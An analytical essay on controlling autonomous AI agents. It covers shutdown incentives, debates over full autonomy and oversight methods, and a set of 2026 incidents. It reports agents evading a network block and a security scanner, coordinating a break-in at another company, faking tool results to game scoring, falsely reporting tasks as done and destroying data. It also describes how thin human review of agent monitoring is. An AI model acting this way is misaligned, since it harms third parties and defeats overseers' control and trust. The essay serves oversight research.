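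An agent that has finished learning our preferences can do without an off switch only if it has learned them correctly. In a comment on *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that designers would still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer once it has all the evidence. Many researchers want agents that accept correction because they doubt they can build such a procedure.

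*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if a system's designers make a mistake. In its example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and a safe one is worth 1. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the system values the bad outcome at 54. A faulty system always takes the risky action. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the other 95% can make up. Telling the system to shut down doesn't help, because it calculates a higher value for continuing.

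Carey then has the programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that the system obeys the instruction whatever it calculates. The person can now get an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid situations where the shutdown instruction works, it does, and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this either, because a system that works properly would then shut down too.

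This is the most serious criticism, since people want an off switch mainly for failures they didn't foresee. An incentive that depends on the designers making no mistakes is a poor substitute for a switch that works regardless.

The agent's reasoning is also open to doubt. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning, or might not learn our actual preferences even if it does. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thornley's proposed solution, which doesn't rely on uncertainty, is an agent with no preference between being stopped early and being stopped late. The refund agent would then care how well it handled the messages it got to, but not how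 many it got to before someone switched it off. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims a complete formal solution that gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority, with deference first and the task last.

None of this establishes how today's agents behave, because developers don't build language models to calculate E[max(u, 0)]. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps and bases the agent's incentive to ask on learned rewards instead of uncertainty about the person's goals, which is closer to how developers train language models. The off-switch game does show that the fifth premise doesn't hold for all agents. Whether an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown depends on whether it is designed correctly.

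### Mitchell and colleagues' case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face claim that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the more risks to people arise. They object only to developing agents at the top level of their autonomy scale, which can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

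To reach this conclusion, they collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them under 14 values, and considered how more autonomy affects each one. For five values, including efficiency and helpfulness, they find that both benefits and risks grow. An agent that does more alone saves more time if it is accurate, but if it is inaccurate, it leaves errors that take time and effort to sort out. For the other nine, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy, they conclude that the risks grow.

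Security is Mitchell and colleagues' clearest reason for opposing agents that write their own code. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which code an agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that nobody foresaw. They also worry about trust, because people are more likely to believe a system's mistakes if it is usually right.

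They consider the view that full autonomy would help build artificial general intelligence, which might help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy but many foreseeable harms.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

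This powerful example supports the third premise better than it supports a ban on fully autonomous agents. The warning computers weren't agents and didn't write code. Their output was harmless because people had to decide what to do about it. A simple reactive system with the authority to launch missiles would have been far more dangerous than an agent without that authority.

The definition also causes problems. Many coding agents already write and run programs as part of ordinary work. If a sealed container counts as a constraint, an agent that runs code inside one isn't fully autonomous, and the recommendation applies only to agents with no effective limits, which few people would defend. If the container doesn't count, the recommendation rules out a lot of useful software, some of which can't affect anything outside its container. Even an agent that can only use the tools its developer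 provides could empty a bank account if one of those tools makes bank transfers. Mitchell and colleagues use this example under the heading of flexibility.

Their claim that risk increases with autonomy also comes from analysing how people describe agents, not from measuring harm. They say that errors cascade over many steps, which is plausible, but they give no data on how often this happens or how often agents recover.

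### Authority and reversibility

The bank transfer suggests instead that risk depends on what a system is allowed to do and whether people can undo its actions, rather than on its autonomy. If the shop raises the fixed rule's limit from £50 to £5,000, the rule is no more autonomous, but its largest possible mistake is 100 times bigger. Conversely, an agent that works alone on a copy of last year's orders can do little harm.

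Recent proposals for governing agents tend to support this argument. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) divide a system's authority into the data it may see, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They want the last three controlled at the moment of action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

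This view explains the examples better than a simple ranking by autonomy does, but autonomy still matters because a system with more freedom can combine its permissions in ways that nobody considered. Suppose the shop's software may read customer records and send emails. A fixed rule that looks up an address and sends a receipt can't do much harm with these permissions, but an agent can be tricked into emailing the whole customer list to a stranger. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that operations that seem safe individually could combine in harmful ways.

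Authority therefore limits the damage the system can do, and autonomy affects how likely it is to reach that limit by a route nobody checked. A shop usually can't list and block every harmful combination, so it has to worry about the agent's autonomy as well. The same difficulty in listing every case is why it wanted an agent instead of a rule.

### Errors that people add

The calculation of a check's value assumed that the person never makes anything worse, but people sometimes overrule correct decisions. Suppose the person still repairs 90% of the agent's errors but also spoils 1% of its correct steps. The chance of getting all 100 steps right is then 33%, lower than the 37% the agent achieves alone. The check does more harm than good once the person spoils more than about 0.9% of the correct steps.

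That threshold is so low because the agent is right 99% of the time, which gives the person 99 correct steps to spoil for every wrong one to repair. If the agent were right 90% of the time, the person could spoil up to 10% of the correct steps before the check did more harm than good. Checks that improve a less accurate agent's work can therefore make a more accurate agent's work worse, even when the same person does them.

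This is a real objection to having people check everything, but its strength depends on how often people spoil an agent's correct work, which would have to be measured for each job. It also depends on counting all errors as equally bad. In the shop, wrongly refusing a payment delays a refund by a day, while wrongly approving one loses £38. If the manager can refuse payments but can't change them, most of the errors the manager adds will only delay refunds. The objection is therefore strongest where delay is dangerous, as it would be if a driverless car had to wait for permission to brake.

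### Whether ordinary safeguards are enough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their analysis excludes military AI.

They reject the idea that control means a person approving every action. In most cases, they say, requiring approval removes so much of the benefit of automation that either the person approves actions without checking them or a less safe competitor that skips the approvals wins the business. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Audits test a system before and during its use. Circuit breakers stop it automatically if it crosses a threshold, and fail-safes put it in a safe state if it malfunctions. Under the principle of least privilege,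 a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible.

In the shop, this might mean controls that don't require anyone to watch the agent work, such as a payment tool that can only refund the original card, a daily limit of £2,000, a one-day delay before money leaves the account, and a weekly audit of a sample of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the fourth and fifth premises, by discussing a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They argue that an organisation wouldn't give a system important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. A robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything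 that mattered. A system might deceive people by behaving well only until it had enough power, but they regard this as an engineering problem, and say that developers already test for such deception and that AI can help detect it.

They expect companies to be careful because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, with regulation filling the gaps. Their evidence includes driverless cars, where Waymo, known for caution, did better than Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records. This is encouraging, but a crash is easy to attribute to the car's manufacturer. They concede that social media companies faced less pressure because the harm was much harder to trace to their products. Agents could resemble either case, since a wrong refund is easy to trace but a gradual leak of customer data might not be.

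*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, calls it deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. A more specific problem is that the original essay's answer to the paperclip example assumes that failing an early test is harmless. That is true of a robot that steals paperclips, but some of the incidents of 2026 showed that it is less true of an agent that can reach the internet from its test environment, because such an agent can do real damage before anybody has decided to trust it.

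Narayanan and Kapoor do not really dispute that more autonomy needs more control. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, and warn that letting AI systems complete larger tasks end to end will increase risk because people will understand and control less of what happens. They disagree with Mitchell and colleagues about what kind of control is needed and whether it already exists.

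The case for more control is strong on the first four premises. Limits, delays and audits reduce the harm from accumulated errors and bad guesses, whether a person or an agent makes them. The fifth premise is harder, because an agent that treats a spending limit as an obstacle may look for a way around it. Least privilege still has some use then, since security engineers developed it partly to stop human intruders, who also look for ways around limits. But a shop that relies on it has to assume that its own refund agent might act like an intruder, and few shops set up their payment systems on that assumption.

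## What agents did when they went beyond their instructions

In several cases in 2026, AI agents acted like intruders. In the worst case, hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers. Most of this happened in tests, often with safeguards turned off. What a case shows about autonomy depends on what people had asked the agent to do, what they had allowed, and who could have noticed.

### Twenty people trying to break six agents

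*Agents of Chaos* reports the widest range of failures. Shapira and colleagues encouraged twenty researchers to break six agents, for instance by impersonating the agents' owners, the people who had set them up and could change their permissions. The agents had ordinary jobs, such as answering email and managing files, but they could run any command on their own virtual computers and rewrite their own operating instructions.

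In the paper's eleven cases, agents obeyed strangers, gave away sensitive information, ran destructive commands and wasted computing resources in endless loops. One agent came under pressure to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email client instead, without properly checking that the information was gone. Several agents reported finishing a job when the state of their computers showed they had not.

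The agents could run commands without approval and decided for themselves when the work was done. The testers noticed the agents' false reports, but an owner who read only those reports would not have known they were false.

Too much autonomy seems an odd explanation for agents obeying strangers. In Castelfranchi's terms, these agents were autonomous from their owners but not from whoever wrote to them, and a more independent agent might have refused. In five other cases in the paper, agents did refuse, including one that wouldn't help fake the sender of an email. The testers were looking for failures and needed only one example of each, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

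### A result posted in the wrong place

The agents in that study mostly waited for people. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the opposite problem in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark, in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions ask participants to submit their results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its test environment blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a way around the block, found one and submitted its results on GitHub.

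The model didn't ask a person about the conflict between the two instructions, though a one-sentence answer could have settled it. Earlier models had given up on the submission when they reached the block.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, and the benchmark arguably benefited. But if the model had published a customer list, closing the page would also have been too late to stop the information from spreading.

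In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and said so, both to the user and in its written reasoning. Nobody had to read this explanation before the model acted. OpenAI noticed these incidents because it was monitoring a limited group of internal users. It paused access to the model and restored it after adding safeguards.

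OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training could improve this. OpenAI gives no figures, but the decline is a direct reason to think that an agent left alone for longer is less likely to stay within its instructions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Its researchers had argued against developing fully autonomous agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but gave them access to an internal service for installing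 software. It left out some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities.

Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. One used the software service to leave a message asking for help, and other agents found it and replied.

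METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack could not have improved any agent's score. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR's analysis classed about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scoring program and about 30 as mainly seeking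 solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent hesitated for this reason and asked for permission. It went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to grant permission, wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 already active on the message board joined in.

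OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this:

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
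| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the software service | Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and traced the break-in to their agents |

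Nobody approved the agents' actions one by one, and the automated monitor that OpenAI used on many other agents wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The missing checks are only part of the explanation, because people looked at the agents' activity on 27 June and let it continue.

Unlike a stuck employee, the agents also had no manager to tell them that a task was broken, and could only ask one another. If the shop gives its refund agent a claim that no record can settle, it should also give the agent an acceptable way to say so.

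The case gives mixed support to the premise that agents will seek access and avoid shutdown whatever their goal. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. But agents volunteered to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn about the scoring program. This is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, although many of them had already concluded that they would fail their own task.

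There are also reasons for caution about METR's findings. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also faked the recorded result of a tool call. The fakes METR found were small experiments meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

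### Tests connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier to reach the internet, but in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents had access from the start. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they can do, including in criminal hands. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's account of 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges in *Incident Report*. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, directed at what were in practice real people and organisations, between 25 and 28 July.

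Those 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so five of the seven models tested took none.

In the case that most worried AISI, a Mythos 5 agent targeted the maintainer of a software project over a sustained period, in a way that may have been deceptive. AISI had not required the agent to get approval before approaching outsiders, but a person still had to accept contributions to the project, and the maintainer rejected the agent's code.

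AISI's general monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, and CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes a statement in which AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. About 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action, but this doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask agents to carry out attacks.

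Anthropic connected some of its tests to the internet by mistake. The Hindustan Times describes four incidents that the company disclosed between July and September:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information after failing in its attempts to abort.
- Opus 4.7, whose target was an invented business, found a real one with a similar name, copied its users' data and erased records.
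- A model that Anthropic uses only for research broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its task, then stopped.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

The Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 cases are weaker evidence of agents exceeding their instructions. Opus 4.7 had a target to attack but attacked the wrong one, partly because the testers had given it access they didn't know about. Opus 4.6 apparently tried to stop but couldn't, because it had no way to hand over to a person.

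### A plan to copy email

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident from a few weeks earlier. The Hindustan Times reports that after a reset of its context (its running record of what it had done and seen), an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent any email, and the incident did no damage.

OpenAI suspects that the behavior was caused by training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. If so, training meant to make agents safer to run unsupervised had an unwelcome side effect. The reset may also have contributed, because an agent that has lost its context depends on its notes or on a person to learn what it was supposed to be doing.

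### Losing $460 million without an agent

Software that isn't an agent can also do great damage when people leave it to run. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in conventional software. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm.

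The software was supposed to take a customer's order and send smaller orders to the market until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. It was allowed to send these without a person approving each one. A technician installing an update had missed one of eight servers, leaving old code on it. That code no longer had a working check for whether an order was filled, so it kept sending more. It produced over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

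This was a reactive system that lost the firm about $10 million a minute, although it had no initiative and made no plans. It gave a fixed response to each incoming order, and it no longer had the one piece of memory that would have made it stop.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which triggered the old fault on those servers as well.

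Speed and access explain nearly all of Knight's loss, but less of what happened at Hugging Face. Knight's software only made trades, which it had permission to do, so an automatic cap on its total position would have limited the loss. OpenAI's agents started without internet access and obtained it, along with access to another company's machines, by routes nobody had listed. Autonomy mattered in that case because the agents could look for a way around a limit.

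### What a fair comparison would need

Pistillo and colleagues describe the incidents of 2026 as the first real-world cases of "bounded" loss of control, meaning events that could cause great damage but people can still contain. They say all of them arose in internal deployment, where AI companies use their own agents. That isn't true of the AISI case, in which a government institute was running its own tests. Besides the cases above, their list includes attempts by agents to hack government websites.

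The many reported incidents don't show that agents often break out of their limits. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of such events, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to the Hindustan Times. But Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it alone had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time that month. Incident reports also leave out agents that meet a barrier and stop. METR's transcripts have the same limitation, because they come from agents that found the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

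None of these reports compares the same task at two levels of autonomy. OpenAI came closest after the break-in, when it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT, but OpenAI had changed the safeguards, not how much the agent depended on people. The earlier models that gave up on posting to GitHub could also work without anyone's approval, so freedom from supervision wasn't enough to produce the behaviour.

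A proper comparison would give one model the same tasks, tools and safeguards in every run. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, the agent would need a person's approval before any action that affects something outside the test. Some of the tasks should be impossible, because OpenAI's agents went wrong on impossible tasks. Researchers would also have to count attempted actions separately from those that took effect. If approval stops the harmful actions but the agent proposes just as many, the person is preventing harm without changing what the agent tries to do.

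Testing whether approval reduces unsanctioned actions would take far more runs than AISI had. Suppose 8% of unsupervised runs include an unsanctioned action that takes effect, and approval cuts this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 550 runs in each group, or nine times AISI's total. They would need still more to repeat the comparison with and without internet access, which would show how much of the harm comes from autonomy and how much from what the agent can reach.

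## Ways of controlling autonomous agents, and the limits of human attention

Requiring a person's approval is one of six main ways to control an agent. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds, for example, can also limit what the agent can access and spend, let a manager interrupt it, monitor and review its work, have it stop and ask when something is unclear, and prepare to shut it down and undo its actions. Each measure replaces something staff provided when they handled every refund themselves.

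| Control measure | Human dependency it replaces | When it acts | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Permission for each step | Before an action | The manager confirms each refund before the agent pays it |
| Limits on access and spending | Access that staff granted case by case | At the moment of an action | The payment tool refunds only the original card, up to £2,000 a day |
| Power to interrupt | Correction during the work | During a run | A pause button blocks further payments |
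| Monitoring and review | A verdict on the result | During a run or afterwards | Software flags odd claims, and the manager reads a sample of cases |
| Stopping to ask | Missing information | When the agent or its software detects a doubt | The agent asks about disputed claims |
| Shutdown with reversal | Correction after a mistake | After something has gone wrong | The shop cuts off the agent's access and cancels payments still on hold |

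### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the agent must wait for their approval, and on the loop if the agent acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. For example, if a manager who oversees a refund agent goes to lunch, refunds wait until the manager returns if the manager is in the loop, but if the manager is on the loop, the agent keeps issuing them, including any it has approved by mistake.

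Some people use these terms differently. At a September 2026 panel reported by Mondaq, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey described three arrangements. With a "human in command", the agent prepares the work but takes no binding action without sign-off. With a human "in the loop", the person shares the decision and can redirect the agent as it works. With a human "on the loop", the person supervises a repeatable task and steps in when needed. Shah's "in command" is closest to the usual meaning of "in the loop", so a shop whose supplier promises a human in the loop should ask whether the agent will wait for approval before it acts.

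One manager can have both roles. The shop might require the manager to approve refunds above £50 and let the agent pay smaller ones while the manager monitors the list.

### Approvals and limits

If checking a refund properly takes two minutes, staff would spend 82 minutes a day approving 41 refunds, which may be little better than having them send the chatbot's drafts. Anthropic's view, quoted in jc-aiwiki's notes on the company's study of agent use, is that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the research on human attention gives the conclusion some support.

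An approval can also go out of date. Suppose the manager approves a £38 refund for the boots at nine o'clock and the payment joins a queue. At five past nine, the warehouse opens the parcel and finds an old pair of trainers. The manager would now refuse the refund, but the payment system only has a record that somebody approved it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a way to catch such cases. The system gives the agent's authority a version number, which goes up whenever that authority changes. Software at the point where an action takes effect rejects any authorisation with an old number. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42, so the agent has to seek permission again. The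 software can also recheck conditions specific to one action, which is what the shop would need for the boots.

The agent's authority can shrink even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, if the courier's website started showing false deliveries, the shop could require approval for every refund until the courier fixed the site. Shajari tested the method only in a simulated trading system. The tests show that software can reject outdated actions there, but not how much harm this would prevent elsewhere.

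Limits on access and spending don't rely on anybody's attention. Safin and Balta recommend "tool fencing", which restricts what a tool can reach or which values it accepts. The shop's payment tool, which already refunds only the original card, could also reject any amount above the price of the order.

Limits on the agent can block customers with unusual but honest claims. For example, the agent can't refund someone whose card has expired. A limit of £2,000 a day covers 52 refunds of £38, which is enough for a normal day but perhaps not for the first week of January. Limits also don't catch mistakes that fall within them, so the agent could pay 52 wrong customers every day without reaching the limit.

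Shops can set these limits too loosely if they copy them from a job description. Shajari points out that an employee with access to a payment system also has professional obligations, can be dismissed, and may recognise when a permitted action would be inappropriate. An agent with the same login has the same access without those restraints.

### Interrupting, reviewing and asking

The power to interrupt an agent causes little disruption until somebody uses it, but it depends on people noticing a problem and stopping the agent in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

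If the refund agent handled a message every 30 seconds, it would have dealt with 30 messages by the time of the alert and 36 before anyone looked. It would have finished all 41 more than two hours before the stop. A faster alert would barely have helped at OpenAI, because most of the delay came after a person started the review. Whoever receives the alert needs to know how to stop the agent and have permission to do so without consulting anyone.

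Reviewing work after it is finished lets people choose when to look and how many cases to read, but it means they discover problems later. According to Webull's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, some Claude agents refused parts of a task, and their operators found out only through a manual review three days later. Refusing work is fairly harmless, but an agent that skipped its fraud checks could go unnoticed in the same way.

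The shop's manager has to review refunds while there is still time to cancel the payments. If the manager audits refunds once a week and the bank holds each payment for a day, about six sevenths of the payments will have left the account before the audit. A quick daily audit of a few refunds might save more money than a thorough weekly one, though the weekly audit would be better for finding patterns.

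An agent that stops to ask can save the manager from checking routine cases. Safin and Balta recommend this approach when an agent is reliable on some inputs but not others, and nobody can predict where it will need help. They warn that questions that are too frequent or too vague annoy people and erode their trust. The greater danger is that an agent won't ask if it fails to detect when it is uncertain.

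The shop can reduce this danger by using something other than the agent to detect doubtful claims. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation that uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The designers could have had an expert approve every email, but as the classifier that chose the departments became more accurate, they left out this step and sent an expert only the documents with low confidence scores. The shop could similarly send the manager every claim where the warehouse and courier disagree, whether or not the agent identifies it as doubtful.

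### Shutting down and undoing

Ending the agent's loop stops it from making new decisions but doesn't undo those it has already made, so the shop also has to withdraw the agent's access and cancel any payments it has queued.

Reversing an agent's action is much easier if the shop prepares for it. In one method, which Safin and Balta call "write staging", the agent writes to a draft or pending record, and a separate step makes the change final. If the agent was wrong, someone discards the draft and the real record stays unchanged. Some systems already support this, but for others a developer has to build a waiting area, which delays every change. In the shop, every honest customer would wait an extra day for a refund so that the manager could cancel a few bad ones.

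Safin and Balta's document-sorting system didn't use staging because the people who received its emails could correct any that were misdirected. The shop can't rely on customers to correct its mistakes, because few would report being overpaid.

The default at the end of the waiting period also matters. If pending refunds go through unless the manager cancels them, the manager is on the loop, and every mistake goes through if they don't check for a day. If refunds are held until the manager releases them, the manager is in the loop again and has to approve them as before, though with more time to look.

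### Why supervision weakens

Approval, interruption and review all depend on somebody paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem, mainly using examples from industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes this person worse at both tasks. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. People who stop doing a job also lose the skills they need to take it over, and they have to take over when the work is most difficult.

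Bainbridge also pointed out that if engineers use a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a person can't check each decision as the computer makes it. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The shop's manager may be in this position after a year. A refund looks fine if the amount is plausible and the agent's explanation makes sense, but the manager no longer knows that one warehouse scans parcels before opening them.

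*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews the later experiments. Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation requires, and it appears mostly when people are doing other tasks at the same time. Automation bias means following the system's advice without looking properly for evidence against it. Both affected experts and beginners. Simple practice didn't remove complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias. People were also more likely to miss a failure if the automation had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied.

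These experiments came before language-model agents, which can add a fluent explanation to every proposal. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which AI agents advised people on research decisions. The researchers had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. This is a large effect if people would otherwise have been evenly split between two options, but it may not be if most would have chosen the favoured option anyway. Anthropic has also reported that its own teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

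Supervision can weaken even if the manager's character and workload stay the same, because a better agent gives the manager less to find. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its refunds wrong. With 41 refunds a day, the manager will see a mistake on most days. If a new version gets only 0.1% wrong, a mistake will occur about once every three or four weeks. By then the manager may be approving refunds out of habit.

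This doesn't necessarily make the shop worse off. Suppose the manager caught 80% of the old agent's mistakes and catches only 20% of the new one's. The share of refunds that go out wrong still falls from 0.4% (2% × 20%) to 0.08% (0.1% × 80%), a fifth of what it was, even though the manager has become much less useful. The danger is that the shop relies on the manager to catch the rare case the agent handles terribly, such as an organised fraud, and extends the agent's access because it believes somebody is checking.

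At the panel Mondaq reported on, the technologist Rob Price said more bluntly that "humans are lazy". Sarah Murphy, a lawyer at the video company Colossyan, argued that companies should therefore build oversight into their systems instead of telling people to try harder. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings support Murphy's advice better than Price's diagnosis, since a busy manager who divides attention between refunds and a broken boiler isn't lazy.

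### Fifty transcripts a week

The largest AI developers can't have people approve everything their agents do. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the roughly 30,000 agents at work inside Anthropic made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At ten seconds per decision, checking them all would take about 17,000 full-time reviewers. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month.

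A second system later examines transcripts, the records of what agents did and wrote. Pistillo and colleagues report that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

Anthropic's own figures support this. The company published measures of its oversight in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint's account of them includes both numbers. The figure of 50 also appears in the company's August risk report. A commentary on that report explains that a second stage of software removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers who specialise in controlling AI (rud.is, 2026).

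The ratio of one in 2,000 covers only transcripts that already looked suspicious. AI systems examine the other 99,950 flags and choose which cases people see. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives a flag rate of one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read one in every one or two million. Pistillo and colleagues do this calculation in a footnote, but in their summary they say only that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity.

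The share of all activity is less certain than the share of flags. A billion decisions a month across 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would average only two to five decisions per transcript, which seems very few for agents that do research and engineering. The two monitoring systems may count different things, or many transcripts may come from short jobs that one agent hands to another. The figures also cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

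Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reports that the company escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding runs for review. This looks like a much larger share than Anthropic's, but the two companies may distinguish alerts from reviews differently.

People could read more transcripts than they do. If each took 15 minutes, the 50 would take about 12 hours a week, and three full-time reviewers could read nearly 500. Reading all 100,000 would take 625 full-time reviewers. Agents' transcripts can be extremely long, so each may take several times longer to read, but Anthropic's choice of 50 still reflects how much it trusts its filters as well as how many reviewers it can find.

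Whether 50 is enough depends almost entirely on the filters. Suppose 100 of the week's 100,000 flags are serious. People reading 50 at random would find a serious one about every 20 weeks, but if the filters ranked every serious flag first, all 50 they read each week would be serious. Anthropic has said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which AI summarises cases and people review them, so outsiders can't tell which of these outcomes is closer to the truth.

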